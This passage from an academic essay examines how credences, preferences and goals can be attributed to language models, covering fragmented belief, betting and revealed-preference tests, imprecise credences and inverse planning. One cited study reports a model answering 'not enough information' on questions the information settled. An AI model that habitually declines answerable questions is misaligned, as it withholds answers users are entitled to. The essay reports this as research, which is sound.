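| Forecaster | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |
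| Insurer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | No |

Each row is coherent, because the credence in a flood equals the credence in heavy rain times the credence in a flood given heavy rain. But the table as a whole is incoherent, because the forecaster's credence in a flood is higher than the insurer's credence in heavy rain, and there can't be a flood without heavy rain. An opponent could buy a bet on a flood from the insurer at 0.1, sell it to the forecaster at 0.3, and make 0.2 whatever happens.

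Averaging the rows would give a credence of 0.2 in a flood. The expected damage would then equal the price of the sandbags, so the model would be indifferent under both prompts, and the average would explain neither of its choices. Elga and Rayo also allow each row to have its own utilities, which might be needed if the insurer cared less about the town than the forecaster did.

We could instead attribute one incoherent set of credences to the model. Elga and Rayo argue that this makes it hard to explain how an agent can be sensible without being logically perfect. A sensible agent is never less confident in a conclusion than in a claim that obviously implies it. But a long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps. If credence never falls at any step, the agent must be at least as confident in the proof's conclusion as in its starting point, however unobvious the connection. An agent with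 several fragments can respect each step when thinking about it and still not recognize that the starting point implies the conclusion. This seems a good description of a model that can work through a proof in writing but gets the result wrong when it answers immediately.

### Several lines of reasoning about one patient

Elga and Rayo ask for an English word that ends in "mt". People who know how to spell "dreamt" can still struggle with this, but the answer becomes obvious once something brings the word to mind. Similarly, a model's written reasoning might make some of its information easier to use.

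In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's credence depends on the reasoning it happens to write. They took 30 cases from each of their three domains. For each case, they had a model write five separate passages about how likely an event was, such as a patient having kidney disease, without asking for a number. They then continued each passage five times, asking for a probability. They did this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, collecting 750 probabilities per model in each domain.

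Answers that followed the same passage tended to be similar, and differences between passages accounted for about half of the variance in a case's stated probabilities. For example, the variance would be split evenly if half the passages led to an average answer of 0.3 and half to 0.5, and answers after any one passage had a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance between passages and the variance within them would both be 0.01.

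The half of the variance within passages isn't necessarily random error. Smolin and Wilder asked the model to reason before giving a probability, so each answer followed its own further reasoning. If they had branched the text just before the number, the shared text would probably have explained more of the variance.

The passages also affected decisions. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 passages per case, asked all 16 questions after each one, and again predicted decisions from stated probabilities and stated probabilities from decisions. The predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the probabilities and decisions came after the same passage. This counts against the explanation that the passages only distorted how the model reported its probabilities, because that would have changed the stated numbers but not the decisions. The passages contained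 no new facts about the patient, although they could draw attention to facts the model already had.

A passage that a model writes only once isn't much use as a row in an access table, because we may never see it again. But we could group the passages by what they emphasize. If those that emphasize the patient's age regularly lead to higher probabilities than those that emphasize the absence of diabetes, it might make sense to give each type its own row.

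A model's own answers can have a similar effect. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that when a model repeatedly answers a question with its earlier answers in view, its probabilities drift at first and then settle. These answers aren't new evidence, so they shouldn't make a coherent agent's credence drift in a predictable direction.

### Who holds the credence

Hofweber and colleagues describe coherence as a requirement on beliefs that one subject holds at the same time. If the forecaster and the insurer are the same agent, that agent is incoherent, but two separate agents would merely disagree. An opponent who profited from their disagreement would be like a trader who buys from one person and sells to another.

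Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates for the agent. The choice determines which conflicts count as incoherence:

| Holder of the credence | Where conflicting answers would be incoherent |
|---|---|
| The weights (the numbers that training sets) | Anywhere the model runs |
| The instance | Within one conversation |
| The thread | Within one conversation, even if the company switches models partway through |
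| A persona in one conversation | Within the part of a conversation where the model keeps that character |
| A persona across conversations | Wherever the model has that character |

Few philosophers in this debate attribute an AI system's beliefs to its weights. Beckmann and Butlin report David Chalmers's objections that a model, understood as the weights, is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that quasi-beliefs belong to the thread. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance, because a new model that takes over a conversation receives the text but not its predecessor's activations. In one experiment they cite, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", and its activations represented "rabbit" before it began the line. A model that took over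 halfway through the line could easily choose a different rhyme.

Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously, defining a persona as a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant. In a small experiment, they used a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being. When asked who it was ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the stored activations from its earlier replies to be more like the assistant's, without changing the text of the conversation. The model now called itself a language model all ten times. So two instances with the same weights and text can still differ if someone has edited the activations of one.

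Playing a role doesn't always change what a model believes. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that models playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin keep most of their internal representations of what is true. As with the football fan, a probability stated in such a role is probably the character's credence, not the model's. Other conversations can change these representations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a scripted role-play had the model promote the spiritual power of chakras and finally call itself a god. Its internal representations of true and false answers reversed for questions related to the conversation, but stayed much the same for general questions. Two rows of an access table could therefore agree about most things.

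Goldstein and Lederman are interpretationists, so they would attribute beliefs and desires to whichever entities help most with prediction. According to Beckmann and Butlin, they look for entities whose behaviour fits a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They settle on instances, which they describe as helpful, honest and harmless but also influenced by goals in the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin think adding personas would improve the predictions, because a model can take on a persona such as the "ghost in the machine" without anyone instructing it to.

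Whether a credence is best attributed to a model or to one of its instances may depend on the proposition. If a user tells a model in one chat that the town's floodgate has jammed, only that instance has the information. But much of what a model knows about floods comes from training, so its instances should mostly agree about them. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this view, because answers given after one passage usually helped to predict answers given after another, though less well than answers given after the same passage did.

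### How many fragments are too many

With enough fragments, we could fit any behaviour, because we could give every prompt its own row and fill in whatever credences match the answers. Several philosophers have objected that such a table would merely list dispositions and wouldn't explain anything. Elga and Rayo reply that the rows should be specific enough to capture most of the agent's rational behaviour but general enough to describe it systematically.

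We can test this by requiring each fragment to predict new answers. We first decide which prompts belong to which type, then estimate the credences in each row from some of the answers and use them to predict answers to new questions and new wordings. For example, the insurer's row implies that heavy rain without a flood has a probability of 0.1 and that sandbags are worth buying only below a price of 1. In the forecaster's row, the probability is 0.3 and the price limit is 3. A table with a separate row for every wording makes no predictions about a new wording.

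The fragments should also predict better than simpler explanations. One such explanation is that the model has only the forecaster's credences, and the insurer prompt makes it understate every probability. To lower the probability of heavy rain from 0.6 to 0.2, the prompt would have to divide the odds by 6. We can test this on the probability that the town escapes a flood, which the forecaster puts at 0.7. Dividing those odds by 6 gives a probability of 0.28, but the insurer's row gives 0.9.

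Smolin and Wilder's data contain little sign of separate fragments. If bets and medical decisions drew on two credences that varied independently from patient to patient, the second hidden number Smolin and Wilder tried should have improved the predictions. But they could have missed a constant gap in log-odds between the two credences, because the fitted thresholds would absorb it. They could also have missed fragments that depend on the role, because they didn't ask the models to answer the same questions as a forecaster and as an insurer.

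## What few or incomplete choices leave undetermined

An interpreter who treats the forecaster and the insurer as separate fragments has to estimate each one's credences from a limited number of choices. Suppose the forecaster takes a bet that gains 4 points if there is a flood and loses 1 if there isn't, but refuses a bet that gains 2 or loses 1. If it values every point equally, taking the first bet means its credence in a flood is at least 1/5, and refusing the second means it is at most 1/3. Any credence in that range fits both choices equally well.

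We may also not know how much the forecaster minds losing points. If a lost point counts *w* times as much as a gained one, the 4-point bet is worth taking at credences above *w* ÷ (*w* + 4), and the 2-point bet at credences above *w* ÷ (*w* + 2):

| *w* | Lowest credence | Highest credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

If *w* could be anything from 1 to 2, the credence could be anything from 0.20 to 0.50.

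As with the kidney bets, more bets on a flood can't separate the credence from *w*, but a bet against a flood can. Suppose the forecaster also takes a bet that gains 1 point if there is no flood and loses 1 if there is. If *w* is 2, this bet is worth taking only at credences up to 1/3, so 1/3 is the only credence left in the last row of the table. Over all values of *w* from 1 to 2, the range of possible credences narrows to between 0.20 and 0.41.

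### Tests for a short record of purchases

Savage's theorem assumes a complete ranking of acts, but economists have proved other theorems for a finite record of choices, and Andrews proposes using two of them on language models. The economist Sydney Afriat published one in 1967, about purchases at known prices. If a shopper buys one basket when another costs the same or less, the shopper must like the chosen basket at least as much, and must like it more if the other is cheaper. Afriat's condition is that these comparisons never form a cycle in which any basket is liked more than the next. He proved that purchases meet this condition exactly when they can be explained by a utility function that always favours having more.

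Suppose a model shops with $10 a week. One week, apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. The next week, apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and it buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8, so its choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other, and no utility function fits them. The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious this failure is. It is the largest share of the budget that we can count as available without producing a contradiction. Here it is 0.8.

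In 2023, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four subject areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments. Andrews notes that the experiment used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that richer tests may be harder to pass.

Afriat's test gives no information about beliefs. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives the condition under which a record of purchases fits a credence and a utility function together, assuming that each extra dollar is worth no more to the agent than the one before.

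Suppose a rain ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and a dry ticket pays $1 if it doesn't. A model that found the prices fair would have no reason to buy more of one kind, because an unequal purchase adds risk without raising the expected payoff. So if the model buys more rain tickets when they cost 30 cents and dry tickets cost 70, its credence in rain must be at least 0.3. If it buys more dry tickets when rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets cost 40, its credence must be at most 0.6. Together, these purchases put its credence between 0.3 and 0.6. If the model had instead bought more dry tickets at the first prices and more rain tickets at the second, its credence would have to be both at most 0.3 and at least 0.6, which is impossible.

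The purchases must also respond sensibly to prices. If the model buys more rain tickets and fewer dry tickets than before, rain tickets can't have become more expensive relative to dry ones. Echenique and Saito show that with two purchases and two states of the world, the theory implies only these requirements. An agent with state-dependent utilities must still meet the price requirement but may fail the other one. For example, someone who needs a taxi fare when it rains might spend a small budget mostly on rain tickets and a large one mostly on dry tickets.

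For longer records, the condition covers lists of paired payoffs in which the larger payoff comes first in each pair, and every state and every purchase appears equally often in first and second place. The unknown credences and the unknown value of money in each purchase then cancel out, leaving only the prices. For each pair, we divide the price behind the first payoff by the price behind the second. The product of these ratios can't exceed 1. A computer can check this efficiently.

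A model could have coherent probabilities and pass Afriat's test but still fail the joint test. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no study that applied it to a language model, and none seems to have appeared since. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* comes close, but its prompts included the expected return and risk of each portfolio, so there were no credences to infer.

People's choices often fail to fit expected utility theory. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito found that most people's choices fitted some utility function. People responded to prices in the direction that expected utility theory predicts, but too weakly to be consistent with it. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) applied a nested series of scores to people's portfolio choices to separate a failure to maximize any utility function from a failure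 specific to expected utility. The same scores would be informative about a language model's choices.

### A credence that isn't a single number

The range from 0.20 to 1/3 reflects our uncertainty about the forecaster's credence, which may be exactly 0.27. But the credence may itself be imprecise, in which case a set of probability functions describes the forecaster's belief better than any single function. Further bets keep narrowing the range if the credence is sharp, but at some point they stop narrowing it if the credence is imprecise.

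An agent may have no preference between some options. In 1962, Robert Aumann studied such preferences by dropping the completeness condition from expected utility theory. He showed that a utility function can still assign a higher utility to the preferred option whenever the agent has a preference, but a higher utility no longer implies a preference. In 1986, Truman Bewley proposed that an agent with a set of probability functions prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every function in the set. He also proposed that the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative.

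On Bewley's theory, an agent can refuse a bet without preferring to refuse it, so we learn less from a refusal than we assumed. An agent whose credences in a flood range from 0.25 to 0.6 would take the 4-point bet, which is good at all of them. It would refuse the 2-point bet because that bet is bad at 0.25, but it wouldn't prefer refusing, because the bet is good at 0.6. From these two choices, we can infer only that the lower end of its range is between 0.20 and 1/3. To find the upper end, we have to offer bets against a flood.

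Utilities can be imprecise too. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 1995 that preferences that meet suitable conditions, but need not be complete, can be described by a set of pairs, each a probability function and a utility function. Suppose an agent has two such pairs: a credence of 0.25 with *w* at 1, and a credence of 0.4 with *w* at 2. Both pairs favour taking the 4-point bet and refusing the 2-point bet. But a credence of 0.4 with *w* at 1 would favour taking the 2-point bet. We would therefore lose information if we reported separate ranges for the credence and *w*.

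### The sweetening test

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have a gap in its preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) illustrates the usual way to tell which with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother, and who finds neither option better. Suppose he then learns that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he thought. If he had been indifferent, he would now prefer to join the Free French, so if he still has no preference, he wasn't indifferent.

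We can run this test on the forecaster by offering it a choice between 100 points if there is a flood and 27 points for certain. Suppose its credences range from 0.20 to 0.33 and it follows Bewley's rule. It has no preference between these options, and it still has none if we raise the sure amount to 28 points, though it prefers 28 points to 27. It prefers the sure option only when the amount passes 33 points, so continuing to raise the amount also measures the upper end of its credence range.

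Some philosophers hold that one option in a hard choice is always at least as good as the other, and that the chooser just doesn't know which. Wang disagrees, because the student could know exactly what each option would achieve and still find the choice hard. An interpreter can use the test without resolving this dispute, since on either view a slight improvement to one option fails to produce a settled preference.

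### What a forced choice hides

An agent with a gap in its preferences still has to answer "A" or "B" when those are the only answers allowed. Wang points out that the economic theory of revealed preference assumes that preferences are complete. Tak and colleagues used a completeness test that also allowed "Indifferent", but they counted answers such as "incomparable" as failures, so a model with a gap could pass only by reporting a preference or indifference it didn't have.

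Repeated sampling may reveal a gap if the model picks at random when it has no preference. The forecaster would then choose the gamble about half the time against any sure payment from 20 to 33 points. But a forecaster that alternated between credences of 0.20 and 0.33 would produce the same pattern, as in the chatbot version of Ramsey's method.

To distinguish a gap from two alternating credences, we can offer payments of 22 and 31 points as separate choices in the same context. A model with either credence would choose the gamble both times or neither time. A model that picked at random would choose the gamble over 31 points but 22 points over the gamble in about a quarter of contexts, and no single credence fits that pair of choices.

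A model may also fill a gap with something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, which makes its choices look decisive. Ajayi and colleagues observed that models mostly chose firmly in single comparisons, even where their choices were inconsistent with one another. We could test for a gap using the choice GPT-4o faced between $3,000 and a car. If it took whichever option came first, even when we raised the offer to $3,100, but reliably chose $3,100 over $3,000, that would be some evidence of a gap. It could also mean that the model had only a rough idea of what the car was worth.

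Averaging over orders can hide how much a model's choices depend on order. Suppose a model judges lying worse than disloyalty with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.2 in the other. The average is 0.55, which looks like a weak judgment that lying is worse. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of stories in two orders, and read the choice probabilities from the first token. Of the 60 resulting sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking when a probability of at least 0.5 counted as agreement, but only 8 did when the threshold was 0.9. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging gave four of the five models a clear ranking, but none of these rankings matched any from the individual sets.

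These models answered without written reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that reason before answering. A weak or unstable ranking also doesn't prove that a model has gaps, since noise and sensitivity to wording could produce the same ranking.

It seems simpler to let the model answer that it has no preference, as *Mind the Gap* did. Dropping the neutral answers about values in the abstract made the remaining preferences predict forced choices in concrete dilemmas better. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. This suggests that the model had no firm preference in many of the comparisons where it gave a neutral answer. But a model that answers "Depends" might have a preference gap or just need more details, so we would still need to improve one of the options slightly and ask again to find out which.

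Adding a neutral option can also create a bias. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) gave models incomplete information about other agents' preferences and asked which item an agent preferred. With the added option "there is not enough information to decide", Gemini 2.5 Pro became better at recognizing questions without an answer, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also chose that option when the information given determined the answer. A model might overuse "no preference" in the same way when asked about its own preferences.

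### Whether credences ought to be sharp

A model that chooses the gamble over 31 points and then 22 points over the gamble ends up with one gamble and 22 points. It could have had one gamble and 31 points. Adam Elga used a similar case in 2010 to argue that a rational agent's credences must be sharp. He imagines two bets, offered one straight after the other:

- lose $10 if a hypothesis is true, win $15 if it is false
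- win $15 if the hypothesis is true, lose $10 if it is false

Suppose an agent is offered a bet on a hypothesis and a bet against it, and taking both guarantees a gain of $5. If the agent values every dollar equally and has a sharp credence in the hypothesis, the bet against it is worth taking when that credence is below 0.6, and the bet on it when the credence is above 0.4. At least one of these conditions always holds, so the agent never refuses both bets. But an agent whose credences range from 0.1 to 0.8 prefers neither bet to refusing it, so Bewley's rule allows it to refuse both and miss the sure gain.

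We could add a rule that an agent who refuses one bet must take the other. Elga objects that refusing the first bet doesn't change what the second can win or lose, so it shouldn't affect whether the agent takes the second. One reply is that an agent who knows both bets are coming can compare whole plans, and taking both is better than refusing both whatever happens. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued in 2014 that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's conditions are too strong. I find this convincing for an agent that knows about both bets, but it doesn't help a language model that receives them in separate chats.

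Elga's argument is about what credences should be like, so a model could have imprecise credences even if he is right. Refusing both of his bets wouldn't be enough to show that it does, because a model with a sharp credence of 0.5 that counts losses double would also refuse both. It would value each bet, which wins 15 or loses 10, at 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20 = −2.5.

### Bets with unknown odds

Imprecise credences might also explain why people avoid unknown odds. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. As *Risk, ambiguity and quantum decision theory (2007)* explains, most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but prefer to bet on the urn with known odds. If they had sharp credences and cared only about the prize, they would have to think red and black were each less than 50% likely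 in the unknown urn, so the two credences would add up to less than 1.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that such agents judge each option by the probability in their set that is least favorable to it. If the credence in red ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so does the credence in black, and a $100 bet on either is worth $30 to someone who values every dollar equally, while the same bet on the known urn is worth $50. This agent can compare any two options, so the sweetening test would find no gap in its preferences even though its credences are imprecise.

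It could show up in purchases instead. An agent who used this rule, with credences in rain from 0.3 to 0.6, would buy equal numbers of rain and dry tickets whenever a rain ticket cost between 30 and 60 cents and the pair cost $1. Echenique and Saito show that some kinds of purchase records can't distinguish this rule from ordinary expected utility, so an experimenter would have to choose the prices carefully. Among the people Echenique and colleagues studied, the rule didn't explain any choices that expected utility couldn't.

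Tak and colleagues gave small open models a version of Ellsberg's choice. The models could try to win a prize by drawing a red ball from either an urn with 25 red balls out of 50 or an urn with an unspecified mix. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo3-7B seemed neutral because its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

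Choosing the known urn is weaker evidence of imprecise credences than it looks. A model with a credence of 0.45 in red from the unknown urn would also choose the known one, and the experimenters would have to offer bets on black to rule this out. A model with a sharp credence of 0.5 could also choose the known urn every time if it broke the tie with a mild preference for stated odds. Both urns always offered the same prize, so the results don't show how much a model would give up to avoid unknown odds. Raising only the unknown urn's prize, from $30 to $31 and then further, would measure this.

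## Inferring beliefs and goals together from a course of action

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers designed the choices. Someone who only watches an agent act has no bets to work with, but can see the sequence of its actions. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) describe Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost certain it was closed but needed a book badly enough to go anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may only want to use the night drop box.

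Inverse planning is a way to weigh such explanations against each other. A planner works out what to do from beliefs and goals, and the observer runs this process backwards. The observer assumes that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it usually picks the best action but sometimes doesn't:

chance of an action ∝ exp(β × its expected utility)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.72) to the power *x*. If β is 0, the agent acts at random, and as β grows, it picks the best action more reliably. The near-rational agent in the medical example followed this rule with a β of 5. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to score each pair of belief and desire:

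probability of the pair, given the actions ∝ probability of the actions, given the pair × prior probability of the pair

The prior probability is how likely the observer thought the pair was before seeing the agent do anything.

### A walk in two steps

Suppose Omar leaves his office for lunch and sees a Korean food truck nearby. Another truck, either Mexican or Lebanese, is parked out of sight behind a building. We know that Korean food is his second choice, but not which of the other two he likes best. Lunch from his favourite truck has a utility of 10 for him, Korean food 5, and his least favourite 0. Walking round the building lowers his utility by 2, and walking back lowers it by another 2. He is 80% confident about which truck is there, but we don't know which one he expects. We set β at 1 and start with equal probabilities for the four combinations of favourite truck and expected truck.

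If Omar expects his favourite, going to look has an expected utility of 0.8 × (10 − 2) + 0.2 × (5 − 4) = 6.6, compared with 5 for eating Korean food straight away. Under the formula, his probability of going to look is 0.83. If he expects the other truck, the expected utility of looking falls to 2.4 and the probability to 0.07.

Omar walks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and turns back to the Korean one:

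| Favourite | Truck he expected | At the start | After he goes to look | After he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.25 | 0.46 | under 0.01 |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.25 | 0.04 | under 0.01 |

We can infer from Omar's first action that he probably expected to find the truck he likes best, but not which truck that is. His second action, turning back, is strong evidence that he prefers Mexican food, because it has a probability of 0.95 if he does and less than 0.001 if he prefers Lebanese.

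By then Omar can see the truck, so whether he turns back depends only on what he likes. His choice still changes our view of what he used to believe. The probability that he had expected the Mexican truck rises from 0.5 to 0.92, because the first action had linked his belief to his desire. If he were more erratic, with β at 0.5, the 0.92 in the table would be only 0.74.

### The food-truck experiments

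Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed 16 people animations of a student looking for lunch among Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks. The trucks could park in only two spots on campus, one of which the student couldn't see at first. The animations differed in the shape of the building, the student's starting point and the path he took. The participants rated how much the student liked each truck, and how strongly he had believed at the start that the hidden spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

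The researchers compared these ratings with the output of an inverse planning program. The program evaluated many combinations of utilities and starting beliefs, subtracted 1 from the student's utility for every step, and updated his beliefs with whatever came into view. Across the 54 animations they analysed, its estimates correlated at 0.90 with people's ratings of desire and at 0.76 with their ratings of belief.

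Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, compared the program with simpler ones on 73 animations:

| Program | Correlation for desire | Correlation for belief |
|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
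| Uses only cues such as movement towards a truck | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Both papers describe 78 scenarios and the same 17 recruits, one of whom misunderstood the instructions, so they appear to analyse the same judgments, and the 2017 paper isn't an independent replication. It does add a new experiment, in which 176 people saw only a path and had to infer where three food carts were. The correlation in that experiment was 0.91, against 0.61 for the cues.

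In the first experiment, though, the cues predicted ratings of belief almost as well as the full program did. This required ten fitted weights, and the cues' predictions mostly fell into two clusters. The full program also predicted ratings of belief less well than ratings of desire. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum suggest that this is because actions reveal what someone wants more directly than what she believes. For example, when a thirsty person reaches for a glass, the movement shows that she wants it more directly than it shows what she thinks is in it.

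These correlations show that people interpret others by something like inverse planning. They can't show whether inverse planning infers beliefs and desires correctly, because the animated student had none. Baker and colleagues think that people probably do plan efficiently when they walk to get food, but that observers may also assume efficient planning in situations where people plan badly.

### Planners with biases

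To this kind of observer, a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day looks like someone who wants to smoke. Treating the lapses as noise doesn't help, because random errors wouldn't lead to smoking every day. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) therefore had their program infer biases and false beliefs along with preferences. One bias was towards immediate rewards. The program modelled it by dividing the utility of an outcome *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* is the strength of the bias.

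Suppose donuts are worth 6 to Alice, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10, and *k* is 1. When the donuts are three steps away and the café is five, their discounted values are 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 and 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67, so she sets off for the café. Her route takes her past the donut shop. At its door, the donuts are worth 6 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3, so she buys donuts instead. Someone with the same weakness who foresaw this might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

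The longer route has other explanations. The walker may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain such a path, without telling them what the walker knew, false beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations than avoiding temptation. The program ranked them higher too, because avoiding temptation explains the path only if the utilities fall in a narrow range.

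In another test, the agent ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The program put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A version without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. Of 50 people, 54% (±7 percentage points) said the agent preferred the café. This near-even split is some evidence that people don't infer what someone values most just from what that person chooses most often.

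### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

Every bias we allow for adds another possible explanation of the same path. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming anything about the agent's biases. They model the agent as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. They suppose the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

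Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. Omar's behaviour fits all of these pairs:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever Omar would do, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Omar would do, 0 for anything else |
| Does what Omar would do, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |

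The first planner is perfectly rational, the second is anti-rational, and the third has no goals. The formula for a noisily rational agent has the same problem. It multiplies β by the expected utility, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. Only the researchers' assumption that β was positive kept the food-truck program from inferring that the student hated Mexican food and was trying to eat what he disliked.

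Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is not the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair that fits lets us work out the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each pair in the table adds only a few instructions to a program for the behaviour, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be. A pair that people would find reasonable also has to record which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra information makes its program longer, though they offer this step as a conjecture.

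The point about opposites doesn't need the conjecture. If we found the right pair of planner and rewards, we could reverse both with a couple of extra instructions. Those instructions could be very long in a sufficiently odd programming language, but not in a reasonable one. Either version can be used to predict where Omar will eat, but someone who wants to buy him a lunch he'll like has to choose between them.

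One reply is that every method in this field needs assumptions like these, and that assumptions about the planner serve the same purpose here as the axioms in Ramsey's method. The axioms alone would not exclude an anti-rational Ann. If we reverse all her preferences, they are still transitive, and her utilities with their signs changed represent them. Ramsey's method excludes her only because it also assumes that she chooses what she prefers.

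Armstrong and Mindermann more or less accept the reply. People do read each other's goals, and often agree about them, so they must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough to infer the rest from data. We can test some assumptions about a planner by checking how well the planner predicts new actions, just as we could refute Ramsey's axioms by finding a cycle of preferences. But no observed behaviour could refute the assumption that β is positive. An interpretationist might add that having a goal partly consists in tending to pursue it, in which case no agent could always act against its goals.

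### Recovering what an agent takes the world to be like

If we can give an agent a goal and see that it tends to achieve it, we have less reason to worry that its goals are reversed. We can then ask what it believes about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the missing counterpart to planning and inverse planning. Planning produces behaviour from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse planning has usually inferred a goal from behaviour and the environment. Richens and colleagues recover the model of the environment from behaviour and a goal, where the model is the probability that each action will lead to each outcome.

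Suppose a robot will press a button 10 times, and each press sometimes opens a hatch. We give the robot a compound goal, which it can achieve by committing itself either to the hatch opening at most *r* times or to it opening more than *r* times. We can tell from its actions which it has picked. If the hatch opens on 30% of presses, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A robot that is as successful as possible therefore commits itself to "more than *r*" when *r* is 2 and to "at most *r*" when *r* is 3. From this switch, we can work out that the probability of the hatch opening on each press is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 presses, the range would be about 0.296 to 0.306.

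Ramsey also inferred a credence from the point where an agent switches from a gamble to a sure outcome, but he first had to measure how much the outcomes were worth. Richens and colleagues don't need to, because both ways of achieving the goal count equally as success, so the agent only has to choose the more likely one. They get a fine scale by having the action repeated, whereas Ramsey got his from utilities.

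Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate δ. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent must achieve at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance of success. They prove that the recovered probability then differs from the true probability *P* by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

When *P* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, this is about 0.10 for goals of 50 steps and 0.05 for goals of 200. An agent that pursues only immediate results reveals nothing useful about the probabilities, because it can succeed without knowing them. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked on agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

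The theorem lets us recover an approximately correct model of the real environment, because an agent can't succeed at so many goals unless its behaviour reflects how the world works. To recover the agent's own beliefs, including false ones, we have to assume instead that its behaviour is nearly optimal according to its own model. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure then returns that model. A robot that wrongly thought the hatch opened half the time would switch at 5, and we would recover a probability near 0.5. This assumes that the agent has a model, as Ramsey assumed that people have credences. It requires less than Savage's theorem, since the agent needn't rank all its options or plan perfectly.

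Richens and colleagues' proof covers only agents that see the whole environment and always act the same way in the same circumstances, which excludes a language model that samples its answers. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that act partly at random, although the recovered model is less accurate when they do. Neither proof shows that an agent uses the recovered model to plan.

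### Language models in a maze

Researchers have begun to apply related methods to language models, mostly to infer goals alone. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that best explains an agent's behaviour. *IR³* (2026) uses it to reconstruct the objective a model learned in post-training. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) assigns a probability to each of many possible reward functions, because several can explain the same answers. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also covers beliefs, but it asks models to state them and studies only single decisions. In other work the language model is the observer, as in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), where GPT-4o infers someone's tastes from what she eats at work.

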